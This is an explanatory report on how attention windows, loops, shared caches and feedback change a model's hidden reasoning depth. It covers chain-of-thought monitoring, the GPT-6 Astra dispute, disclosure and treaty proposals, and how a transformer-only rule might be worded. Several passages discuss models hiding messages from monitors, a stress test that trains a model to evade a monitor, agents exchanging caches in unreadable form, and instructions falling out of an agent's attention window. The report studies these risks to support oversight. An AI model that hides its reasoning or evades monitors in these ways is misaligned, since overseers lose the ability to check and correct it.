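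If Gemma 3 1B ran all its layers twice for each token, its depth would rise from 1,954 to 3,876 gates. Its windows reduce its depth by 132 gates. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling doubles the depth of transformers only every three to four years. A developer could get the same increase at once by running a whole model twice per token, though a looped model with fewer layers might be no deeper than an ordinary one.

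In a windowed model, loops also extend the reach. Each pass through all the layers lets information move up to L(W − 1) tokens further, so k passes give a reach of k·L(W − 1).

### Sharing the cache between loops

If every loop keeps its own cache, a later token's first loop can read only what earlier tokens produced at the same stage of their first loop. The total depth is then the depth of one pass times the number of loops, however long the text is.

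But separate caches use a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software stores keys and values for every layer in every loop, so 32 loops need 32 times the cache of a single pass through the same layers. Designers can save memory by letting several loops share a cache, which the Huginn paper also proposes. Sheffield and colleagues warn that sharing a cache makes the hidden depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

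Example:

A model runs eight loops per token but stores only four sets of keys and values. Loop 5 overwrites the set from loop 1, loop 6 overwrites the set from loop 2, and so on.

1. The first token runs through all eight loops. The set for loops 4 and 8 now holds the result of loop 8.
2. In its fourth loop, the second token reads that set, so it continues from a result that has already been through eight loops.
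3. The second token then finishes its own loops 5 to 8. The longest chain is now 8 + 5 = 13 loops.
4. Every further token adds another five loops. After 1,000 tokens, the chain is 5,003 loops long.

With separate caches, the chain would still be eight loops long. A sliding window doesn't prevent the growth, because the chain only needs to pass from each token to the next, and a window of two tokens would be enough for that.

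The model still has to produce tokens to continue this chain, but the tokens need not express any of the reasoning. They could be filler. (The design of a closed model therefore matters as well as its number of loops, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the next section shows.)

### Feeding later layers back into earlier ones

Feedback can have the same effect without loops. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Feedback Transformer, which merges the vectors from all layers at a token into one memory vector. Every layer at later tokens then reads these memory vectors instead of the usual keys and values from the layer below.

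The bottom layer can therefore read the top layer's output at the previous token and continue from there. With L layers and T tokens, the hidden chain can be L × T layers long. The memory can cover a fixed number of recent tokens, so such a model could have a window in every layer and still have no limit on its hidden depth.

Fan and colleagues tested this with programs of 100 random statements, such as "set x to 5" or "if x is 4, add 1 to y". The model had to track the variables and print their values. In an ordinary transformer, each updated value is available only one layer higher than the previous one, so the model eventually runs out of layers.

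| Model | Accuracy, 3 variables | Accuracy, 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| LSTM, a classical recurrent network | 82.8% | 32.1% |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1% | 92.6% |

The LSTM has to fit all the variables into a single vector, which may explain why it did worse with five. In another test, a model had to remember the colour of an object while moving down a long corridor. The ordinary transformer got worse as its memory covered fewer steps, but the Feedback Transformer still worked with a short memory.

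These were small models on artificial tasks, but the results show that training can make use of the longer chain. The design also brings back the main weakness of recurrent networks, which is that the model must process training text one token at a time.

### Feedback once per block

*TransformerFAM* (Hwang, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2024) reduced this disadvantage by updating the memory only once per block of 1,024 tokens. The model reads a window of up to 4,096 tokens. Each layer also has 64 memory vectors, which summarise the current block and the previous memory.

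It passes each layer's memory to the same layer in the next block and, unlike the Feedback Transformer, does not send results from late layers back to early ones. A path can therefore reach the next block without moving up a layer, but only once per block, so the longest chain is roughly L plus the number of blocks.

Example:

The smallest model that Hwang and colleagues tested has 18 layers. A text of 260,000 tokens contains about 254 blocks, so the chain can be about 270 layers long, compared with 18 with windows alone. If the memory went from the top layer to the bottom one instead, the chain could be 18 × 254 = 4,572 layers long.

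After fine-tuning on the task, this model found a passkey at the start of texts with up to 260,000 tokens of filler. A version with windows alone fell far short of its theoretical reach. The 24-billion-parameter version gained less on more realistic long-text tasks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, it scored 23.0, compared with 22.6 for the windowed version.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that these improvements are not substantial. Their tests also measure memory rather than multi-step reasoning, so they don't show whether the model uses the extra depth for hidden reasoning.

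### Why Transformer-XL's cache is different

Transformer-XL (2019) processes text in segments and keeps the vectors from the previous segment so that the current one can read them. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that the output of one layer in the old segment becomes input to a higher layer in the new one. The name "recurrence" is therefore misleading, although Transformer-XL is known as a recurrent transformer.

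In the equations in *Efficient Transformers*, layer n reads the previous segment's vectors from layer n − 1, so each step into a new segment also moves up one layer, as in a sliding window. The hidden chain is therefore at most L layers long. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that information can travel at most L times the length of the stored memory.

ERNIE-Doc, which the survey also describes, removes this limit with a small change. Its layer n reads the previous segment's vectors from layer n itself, so a path can move from segment to segment without moving up a layer. The model in *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) goes further by passing a few memory vectors from the end of one segment's computation to the start of the next, so a path can go through all the layers again in every segment.

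The table compares these designs. It counts layers rather than gates and ignores how long the sums within each layer are.

| Design | Which earlier results can layer n read? | Longest hidden chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention or sliding window | those of layer n − 1 | L |
| Transformer-XL | those of layer n − 1, in the previous segment | L |
| Loops with separate caches | those of the layer before, in the same loop | L × number of loops |
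| ERNIE-Doc, TransformerFAM | its own, once per segment or block | about L + number of segments or blocks |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | those of the top layer, via the bottom one, once per segment | L × number of segments |
| Feedback Transformer | those of all layers, at every token | L × number of tokens |
| Loops with a shared cache | those of later loops, at every token | grows with the number of tokens |

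The same test applies to a key-value cache that an operator saves and reloads in a later session. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that hidden memory can remove any limit on depth if a model can read it, process it further and write it back. An ordinary cache doesn't allow this, because each layer reads only its own entries, which come from the layer below. Reloading the cache makes the information last longer, but the model still can't use it to send results from later layers back to the first layer.

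### What depth can't show about written reasoning

Opaque serial depth limits how many steps a model can take between readable tokens. It does not show whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning whether the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. A model with low depth could still write a misleading explanation, and the reasoning behind some harmful behaviour may be short enough to fit into a single pass.

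Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that readable tokens show only part of a model's state, and not how the model produced it. Their example is a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage at each step. If one draft gives the answer 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Ordinary chains of thought are often more informative because they imitate how people write out their reasoning.

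Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore whether the text stays understandable when they define NLS depth. A model's NLS depth stays the same even if training turns its chain of thought into gibberish, so developers can calculate it before they train the model. Requiring clear English would give them a reason to train the chain of thought to look clear, which might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

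A low score also doesn't rule out hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Transformers can in principle hide information so well that no monitor would detect it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do this. A model might also learn to do this from the output of a deeper model, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose when they train on such output.

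Researchers therefore need to test the text itself. One method is to replace a model's chain of thought with a paraphrase and check whether the model still performs as well. If it does, it probably relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase may be unlike the text the model normally produces.

With a windowed model, researchers would also have to paraphrase text that is still within the model's reach. Changing a passage beyond that reach can't directly affect the next token, even if the passage shaped everything the model wrote afterwards.

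## What would a rule that allows only transformers say?

A rule that allows only transformers seems to be hypothetical for now. As of December 2026, no known law, company commitment or international agreement defines "transformer" or lists the architectures that developers may use, though a little-noticed bill or company policy could.

The nearest real proposals ask developers to disclose how their architectures affect oversight, or restrict research according to how dangerous it is.

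### From a recommendation to calls for a ban

In July 2025, 41 researchers from AI companies and research institutions, led by Korbak and Balesni, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the paper called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety and asked developers to study how to preserve it. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, reports that the paper also recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning. A developer could follow this recommendation and still choose any architecture.

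At a July 2026 workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring, some participants called for a ban on recurrent architectures. They argued that a recurrent model could keep computing without producing tokens, so it might no longer need to write out its reasoning.

Nobody at the workshop expected a model to write down everything it computes. Opponents of a ban can therefore argue that overseers will need tools for reading a model's internal states anyway. Supporters can reply that a ban would limit how much overseers have to explain with those tools.

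A ban on recurrence also differs from a rule that allows only transformers. The ban would permit any new design that isn't recurrent, such as a text diffusion model, while the transformer rule would exclude every design that doesn't meet its definition of a transformer.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Recurrent depth is another name for the looped transformers described in the previous section.

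Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Adler apparently meant an informal norm, since no published rule is known to forbid loops.

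Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses loops. He and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from the same week, calls the figure reassuring and guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. It argues that a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. Raschka similarly points out that reusing layers doesn't in itself hide the chain of thought. A model with more loops may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

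Critics raised several objections to OpenAI's answer.

**The number of loops may be adjustable.** Greenblatt noted that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run the model with many more loops and get better results. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because its number of layers is fixed before training. Huginn, the looped model from the previous section, could use 64 loops even though it had rarely run that many in training.

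**Twice the depth may matter.** The blog post cites experiments in which models needed only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without a chain of thought. (The length of a task is the time it takes a person.)

Example:

Doubling the number of layers equals about 2.6 successive 1.3-fold increases, since 1.3^2.6 is about 2. If each 1.3-fold increase doubles the length of the tasks, doubling the layers multiplies that length by 2^2.6, or about six.

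This calculation probably overstates the effect of loops. According to the post, the experiments had several confounding factors, and an extra loop would probably help less than the same number of new layers. The post also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in one test environment.

**Nobody agrees on a safe limit.** The post mentions an earlier criterion by Fabien Roger, under which a model still relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through readable tokens. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 per token, so it could run 250 loops and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, consulted experts on circuit complexity and concluded that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds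 "a fake bound". (Roger counts operations, and Irving probably meant layers.)

**Other companies may go further.** Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. The evidence on whether developers will keep adding loops is mixed. In the blog post's literature summary, the number of loops falls as models get larger, from an average of 32 in Huginn (3.5 billion parameters) to two in Loopie (20 billion). But an AI model wrote the summary, and the person who posted it had not read most of the papers.

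Outsiders can't check Pachocki's figure, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. It's also unclear whether he uses "depth" to cover everything between one readable token and the next or only the layers that process a single token. The difference matters if Astra's loops share a cache, because the hidden chain could then grow with every token.

Pachocki added that he expected chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a rule about architecture would not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

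### A proposal for disclosure

Nine days after the report on Astra, an AI safety organisation proposed a way to settle such disputes with evidence. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to:

- report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with outside verification;
- share evidence about how well people can monitor those models, and let outside experts run their own tests;
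- publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Ideally, companies would report each model's depth relative to an open-weight model's. Verifiers could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims, without needing to see the secret design.

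Redwood Research acknowledges that depth doesn't capture everything. AI agents that exchange parts of their key-value caches can communicate in a form people can't read while adding little depth. Companies should therefore also describe how their agents share information.

Companies could also check what a model can do without a chain of thought. If a new architecture improves this ability much more than it improves the model overall, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning internally.

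The proposal also outlines a stress test. Researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then see whether it can complete the side task without a chain-of-thought monitor catching it. They might first simply tell the model to avoid the monitor, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade it. Outside experts would review such evidence about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design significantly increased depth.

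Redwood Research's requests do not prohibit any architecture. A company could meet all of them and still publish a policy that allows very deep recurrent models, as long as the policy states what evidence would show that such a model is no harder to monitor.

A measure of depth also avoids relying on names. Sheffield and colleagues write that their measure clearly separates today's text-reasoning models, even much larger ones, from designs such as "full-bandwidth transformers". Full-bandwidth transformers can keep processing the same hidden state throughout a text. A rule based on the name "transformer" would allow them, although many supporters of a restriction want to keep them out.

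### A draft treaty that restricts research by its effects

A stricter proposal came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task.

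The draft treaty prohibits any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid another run of that size, whatever kind of attention the model used.

Article VIII of the draft covers research. It restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. Examples include:

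- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways to train advanced AI outside monitored facilities;
- better AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

The article applies to every approach to AI. According to the notes, machine learning might give way to something else, possibly brain-inspired AI or older rule-based systems. In the notes, the transformer is an example of how a new algorithm can rapidly increase capabilities. Under this draft, the authorities could prohibit research on a better transformer while permitting research on a weak recurrent network.

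A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into work that countries must monitor and work they must prohibit. It could also revise the definitions as conditions change or when researchers ask for clarification. Scher and colleagues compare this to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default and let a commission decide on exceptions.

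With a flexible definition, researchers can't always tell from the treaty's text whether their work is legal. A fixed list of permitted architectures would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date. Drafters of a transformer restriction would have to choose between the same two approaches.

Two later proposals for US law, as described, also do not depend on whether a model is a transformer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes an outline that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 30 November 2026. The outline includes independent safety tests and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligent AI.

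### What could inspectors check?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support or check compliance with limits on research, without taking a position on what the limits should be. For a rule about architecture, the most useful might be to review the code for every training run on a large, monitored cluster, looking for new methods that matter to advanced AI. The review could be automated and report only possible violations, so that a company wouldn't have to show its code to human inspectors.

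This check could work fairly well for a transformer restriction, because the code specifies how the layers are connected. It would be harder to identify the architecture from outside measurements such as a chip's power use. Scher notes that automated classification of this kind depends on how a treaty defines the restrictions.

Small experiments are a bigger problem. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so people running a secret project would eventually want to use a large cluster, where inspectors could review their code.

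A review of training code also misses changes that an operator makes after training, such as giving the model a different attention mask or, if it is a looped model, more loops. To detect these changes, inspectors would have to monitor the chips that run the model. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, but notes that the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record. Approval would have to cover the model's settings as well as its weights.

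Inspectors could also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, both of which require little new technology. These methods will be less useful if AI systems do most of the research, since people may then know less about what is being built. Those AI systems would also be easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although Scher points out that monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections.

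### What might the rule protect?

A transformer restriction could serve at least five purposes. Each requires something different to stay the same from one model to the next.

| Purpose | What would have to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | how much a model can compute without writing anything down |
| Interpretability tools that still work | the internal parts that the tools examine |
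| Safety tests that carry over | how a model behaves under the conditions tested |
| Slower capability growth | how much computation a given level of ability requires |
| Successors that keep their predecessors' values | whatever in the weights and training gives rise to those values |

**Readable reasoning** is the purpose with the most support in the proposals above. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) likewise argues that better capabilities must not make AI harder to scrutinise. A rule that allows only transformers would serve this purpose only indirectly, because a developer could comply with a very deep or heavily looped transformer. A depth limit would address the problem directly, but regulators would first have to agree on how to count depth and how much to allow.

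A rule that required attention heads and a residual stream would let researchers keep using and improving the interpretability tools that depend on them. It could also exclude designs that are easier to understand. In small, informal experiments with looped models, for example, researchers have translated the hidden state after a loop into a likely next token. This gives them some view of the computation, though much less than a written explanation would.

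If every new model is a transformer, safety evaluators can compare it with earlier ones and reuse tests they already understand. But a test result may not hold even for the same model after its settings change. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score, for example, collapsed under a narrow attention window. Redwood Research suggests testing again after a significant change in depth. This could catch some changes that a rule about architecture would miss, though a narrower window wouldn't increase depth.

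A rule that allows only transformers might slow capability growth by delaying the discovery of an approach that needs far less computation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that such a discovery could leave governments unable to restrain AI and would be almost impossible to reverse. But developers could still make transformers more efficient under the rule. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

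Example:

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. If the operations needed for the same ability fall by a factor of 3 a year, they would reach 10²² in about 4.2 years, or in just over 13 months if they fall by a factor of 60 a year. The draft treaty does not require approval for runs below 10²² operations, and 16 H100 chips could complete one in about a week.

*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a ban on research into more efficient AI algorithms in general. Its main example of a dangerous breakthrough is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. On this view, a rule that allowed unlimited work on transformers would leave much of the danger in place.

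The most speculative purpose of a transformer-only rule is to help successors keep their predecessors' values. If AI systems design their own successors, the rule could require them to keep the same architecture. A successor could then start from its predecessor's weights, and researchers could compare the two models with the same tools. But two transformers can behave very differently after different training, so a shared architecture wouldn't preserve values by itself. The rule would also have to control the successor's training and require tests of what it has learned.

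### How the rule might be worded

The rule's purpose also affects who it should apply to. A rule meant to slow capability growth would have to cover human researchers, while one meant to preserve values might cover only AI systems that build other AI systems.

Example:

A rule of the second kind might read: "An AI system may train a general-purpose successor only if that successor is a transformer."

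This sentence leaves a lot open. "Successor" might or might not include a fine-tuned copy of the existing model. If the rule covers only training, an AI system could train a permitted model and then change its mask or number of loops. It is also unclear whether one recurrent layer among 50 attention layers would disqualify a model, or whether a transformer may use a separate recurrent model as a tool.

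"Transformer" is the hardest word to define. A definition could list required parts, such as attention heads and a residual stream, or it could exclude particular kinds of recurrence. It could also limit hidden depth or how much a model stores, though such limits could exclude some models that everyone now calls transformers. If the rule let a technical body interpret it, as Article VIII does, that body could decide borderline cases as they arose. Otherwise, developers would have to interpret the definition themselves until a court or regulator disagreed.

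## Would a sliding-window model fall inside the rule?

Whether a sliding-window model falls inside the rule depends on how the rule defines a transformer. A model with a window in every layer has a transformer's parts, and its chains of hidden computation are slightly shorter than with full attention. A definition based on parts or on the length of those chains would include it, but one based on memory would exclude it because its cache stops growing.

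Interleaved models, which keep some global layers, would fall inside under most definitions.

### Five possible definitions

A transformer restriction could define a transformer by:

- its components: information moves between tokens only through softmax attention, and feed-forward blocks do the rest of the work;
- its memory: the model stores more and more as the text gets longer;
- its computational power: in a single pass, the model can't keep one bit of information through a text of any length;
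- its opaque serial depth: the longest chain of hidden computation is at most twice as long as in a full-attention transformer of the same size;
- a list of vetted configurations: an authority has tested this design with these settings.

The limits in the third and fourth definitions are only examples. The table applies the definitions to seven designs, ordered roughly from full attention to recurrence. The state-space layers are like Mamba's. The last design is the Feedback Transformer from an earlier section, with its memory limited to recent tokens.

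| Design | Components | Growing memory | Computational power | Opaque serial depth | Vetted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | inside | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Learned selection | inside | inside | unclear | inside | only if tested |
| Interleaved | inside | inside | inside | inside | only if tested |
| Window in every layer | inside | outside | inside | inside | only if tested |
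| Windows plus state-space layers | outside | outside | outside | inside | only if tested |
| State-space layers only | outside | outside | outside | inside | only if tested |
| Window with feedback | inside | outside | outside | outside | only if tested |
| First design excluded | windows plus state-space layers | window in every layer | windows plus state-space layers | window with feedback | whichever nobody has tested |

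All these verdicts are inferences from how the designs work. No known regulator, court or standards body has ruled on any of them.

### Components

Li and Cotterell define a transformer by four components: an encoder that turns tokens into vectors, a series of attention mechanisms, a series of functions that process each position separately, and a function that produces the answer. The attention mask can be any grid of ones and zeros, so a sliding-window model meets the definition just as a full-attention model does.

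Inspectors could check this definition by reading code, and it would suit a rule meant to keep interpretability tools working. But the definition covers some odd designs.

Example:

With W = 1, each token attends only to itself, with a softmax weight of 1, so the model can't use any earlier text. It still counts as a transformer because every layer has softmax attention and feed-forward blocks.

The definition also includes the Feedback Transformer, because only the connections between its parts are unusual. A stricter wording that allowed no other components would exclude learned selection such as DeepSeek's lightning indexer, which scores tokens without softmax.

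### Growing memory

A model no longer meets the memory definition once it loses its last global layer. But every deployed transformer has a maximum context, at which its cache also stops growing, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude them all.

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a similar problem with depth, which also varies with the length of the text. One option they describe is to evaluate every model at a context of 1 million tokens, whatever its official maximum, and add a clause against models that behave radically differently beyond that length. A memory rule could use the same approach, though nobody is known to have proposed this.

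Example:

An inspector calculates how much larger a model's cache would be at 1 million tokens than at 100,000, ignoring any official maximum. All layers store entries of the same size.

| Layout | Growth of the cache |
|---|---|
| Full attention or learned selection | 10 times |
| Five windowed layers (W = 1,024) for each global one | 9.6 times |
| 99 windowed layers (W = 4,096) and one global one | 2.8 times |
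| Window of 4,096 in every layer | none |

A rule that required at least fivefold growth would exclude the last two layouts, so a developer couldn't comply by keeping a single global layer in a very deep model. But a window of a million tokens would pass, because at these lengths it works exactly like full attention.

### Computational power

In Li and Cotterell's setting, neither local nor global attention can solve the flip-flop task, which requires a model to remember one bit indefinitely, but a state-space layer whose updates depend on the current token can solve it. The third definition therefore separates attention from recurrence, and windowed models count as transformers under it.

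If the rule instead required a model to be no more powerful than full attention, it would exclude interleaved models, because they can recognise more languages than full attention alone. If it required a model to be at least as powerful as full attention, it would exclude models with a window in every layer.

The proofs don't cover learned selection. A head that could select only the latest "set" or "clear" would solve the flip-flop, so the result depends on the details of the selection rule. The proofs also assume that the model has no information about token positions, but most real models have it. In addition, an inspector can't establish a trained model's computational power by testing it. For these reasons, computational power would be a poor basis for a legal rule.

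### Opaque serial depth

A window slightly reduces depth, so the fourth definition includes every windowed model without feedback. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their program needs only a model's architecture, so an authority could apply a depth rule before training starts.

The verdicts on state-space models depend on how the authority counts depth. The table follows Sheffield and colleagues, who combine successive updates to reach a low depth. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks, the depth would grow with every token and these models would fall outside the rule. A model made only of DeltaNet layers might fall outside under either method, because its depth is roughly estimated at 170 gates per layer, compared with 79 for a global layer of Gemma 3 1B.

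Learned selection has to rank the earlier tokens before it reads any. A circuit can compare all their scores at the same time, so the ranking might add 20 to 30 gates to the depth of each layer (also a rough estimate), not enough to double it.

### A list of vetted configurations

A list gives developers a clear answer and can cover settings as well as designs. But it has no natural boundary between transformers and recurrent models, so it could include Mamba and leave out a version of Gemma 3 with a shorter window than usual. The authority would also have to test every new combination of window and ratio, and the 2026 models described earlier already use many.

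### Can small permitted steps add up to a recurrent model?

One argument for excluding windowed models is that they lie on a path from full attention to recurrence, and each step along it is small:

1. Give half the layers a window, as in Gemma 2.
2. Reduce the global layers to one in six or seven, as in Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro.
3. Remove the remaining global layers, as in the first Mistral 7B.
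4. Add a fixed-size summary of older text to each windowed layer, as in RAttention.
5. Shorten the windows to four tokens, so that the summary does nearly all the remembering, as in Song and Chen's models.
6. Feed the results of later layers back into earlier ones, as in the Feedback Transformer.

The last model on the path is a recurrent network. Researchers have built models similar to each of these stages, though never as one sequence, and RAttention's models kept some global layers. Every step might pass a rule that compared each new model only with its predecessor.

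Example:

A rule allows each successor to have up to 10% more hidden depth than its predecessor. The depth can therefore reach 2.1 times the original after eight generations and almost 11 times after 25. If AI systems design their own successors, 25 generations might not take long.

This is a good argument against using the predecessor as the baseline. A rule could instead compare every model with one fixed reference model, which would make the accumulated change visible.

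It is a weaker argument against windows. Although each step is a small engineering change, two of them change what kind of machine the model is. Step 3 stops the cache from growing with the text, and step 6 makes the hidden depth grow with the text. A rule could set its limit at either step, depending on whether it was meant to protect memory or readable reasoning.

### Do interpretability tools carry over?

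According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), interpretability research on transformers has focused on individual attention heads and how they combine. Windowed layers have heads too, so researchers can study them the same way. It is less certain that they will find the same things, and the available evidence comes from interleaved models.

The fullest evidence concerns Google's Gemma 3. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector inside the model as the sum of a few directions from a learned set, which here contains between 16,000 and a million. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic. In each layer, the researchers trained autoencoders on the output of the attention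 heads, the output of the feed-forward part and the residual stream.

About five in six of Gemma 3's layers are windowed, so windows didn't prevent the researchers from building these tools. It is harder to say how well the tools work on windowed attention, because McDougall and colleagues report results by model, depth and location, but not separately for local and global layers. They also note that researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

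The length of the test texts is a bigger limitation. To measure accuracy, the researchers replaced real vectors with the approximations and checked how much worse the model predicted the next token. The texts were 1,024 tokens long. In the Gemma 3 models with a window of 1,024, a local layer can read the whole of such a text, so its mask is the same as under full attention. In Gemma 3 1B, whose window is 512, only tokens in the second half of each text lose access to anything. These results therefore reveal little about how the tools perform on long texts, where the window matters. (This is an inference from the two lengths, not a finding of the paper.)

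The design of some of the tools should suit windows. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward part sparsely, as a sparse autoencoder does a vector. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct links between transcoder directions become linear, which makes it easier to trace what led to an output. A window only removes some of these links, though it can lengthen the routes to trace, because information from outside the window has to pass through several layers.

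A second piece of evidence comes from Gemma 2, another interleaved model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a method that ranks heads by how far they depart from their predicted average behaviour. In the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 208 heads, four of the top 15 were induction heads, the copying heads described in the first section, although the method does not specifically look for them. The researchers had found induction heads the same way in GPT-2, which has full attention.

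The result is encouraging, but nobody has catalogued Gemma's circuits, so the researchers couldn't check it against an independent account. Gemma 2's window is also 4,096 tokens long, so texts shorter than that would not have tested the window's effect.

Other changes to attention can also change where induction heads appear. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model that compresses its keys and values into a smaller shared vector. All five induction heads that the researchers detected were in layer 12, whereas earlier work had found them spread over several layers. The researchers suggest that sharing the compressed vector makes it efficient for these heads to work in the same layer. Five heads in one model are thin evidence, and the change was compression rather than a window. But this model would count as a transformer under the components definition, so meeting that definition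 wouldn't guarantee that earlier findings apply.

Size can cause similar trouble among models with the same design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites research that found circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

So far, the methods have carried over to interleaved models, but researchers have to retrain the tools for each new model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues shortened this training by starting from the base models' autoencoders and training them a little further, which worked because most of the learned directions stay useful. The same approach might work after a change of mask, since the weights stay the same, but no known study has tried it. No comparable set of tools is known for a model with a window in every layer.

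### Do safety tests carry over?

No known study compares how well people can monitor models that differ only in their attention pattern, and none runs the same safety tests on one set of weights with and without a window. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether safety tests carry over to windowed models.

The nearest work concerns looped models. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima tested whether overseers could monitor a looped transformer with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The model had only 2.3 million parameters, and its task leaked information about the reward into the input. The probes gave perfect results at every loop, but so did probes on the model before it had trained on the task and probes on the input alone. The original probes could have been detecting the leak without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. An authority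 that accepted the first result without these controls would have approved a useless monitor.

The LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) tested OpenAI models on long chains of simple arithmetic without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best model did, or about three times as long when the problems ruled out some statistical shortcuts. This test measures hidden reasoning more directly than a count of layers does. But the models also differ in size and training, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to architecture. The test also didn't vary the attention pattern.

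Sheffield and colleagues likewise note that Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and that the cause is unclear.

A window can change what a model is able to do, so it probably has some effect on safety tests. A model that refuses a harmful request in a short test might behave differently in a long session, after the instruction to refuse has left its window.

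### Can instructions pass out of reach?

Operators usually put a model's instructions at the start of the text. These instructions may cover whom the model works for, what it must not do and which values it should follow. A model with sliding-window attention in every layer can attend to them directly only until they leave the window.

Example:

A coding agent has an attention window of 4,096 tokens in each of its 32 layers. Its instructions include "never delete files without asking". After the agent processes 10,000 more tokens of code, that instruction is more than two windows back.

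With a 512-token window, Llama-3.1-8B could not retrieve passkeys placed 1.3 to 2.6 windows back. If the agent behaved the same way, it would probably have lost the instruction by now, even though its theoretical reach is 131,040 tokens.

No known study measures how well windowed models follow instructions from far back in the text. The closest substitute is the needle test, which asks a model to find a fact placed in a long text. These tests may be too easy, because the question at the end tells the model what to look for, while an agent about to delete a file gets no such reminder of its instructions.

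Interleaved models have less of this problem because their global layers can still read the instructions. They may depend on only a few heads to do so. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes earlier research in which a small set of heads copied information from distant parts of a long text. In an interleaved model, only heads in global layers can do this in one step, so a developer who gave the wrong layers a window could remove much of the ability at once. (This too is an inference.)

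Values trained into the weights can't pass out of reach this way, because the model uses the same weights for every token. The risk applies to values and instructions that exist only in the text.

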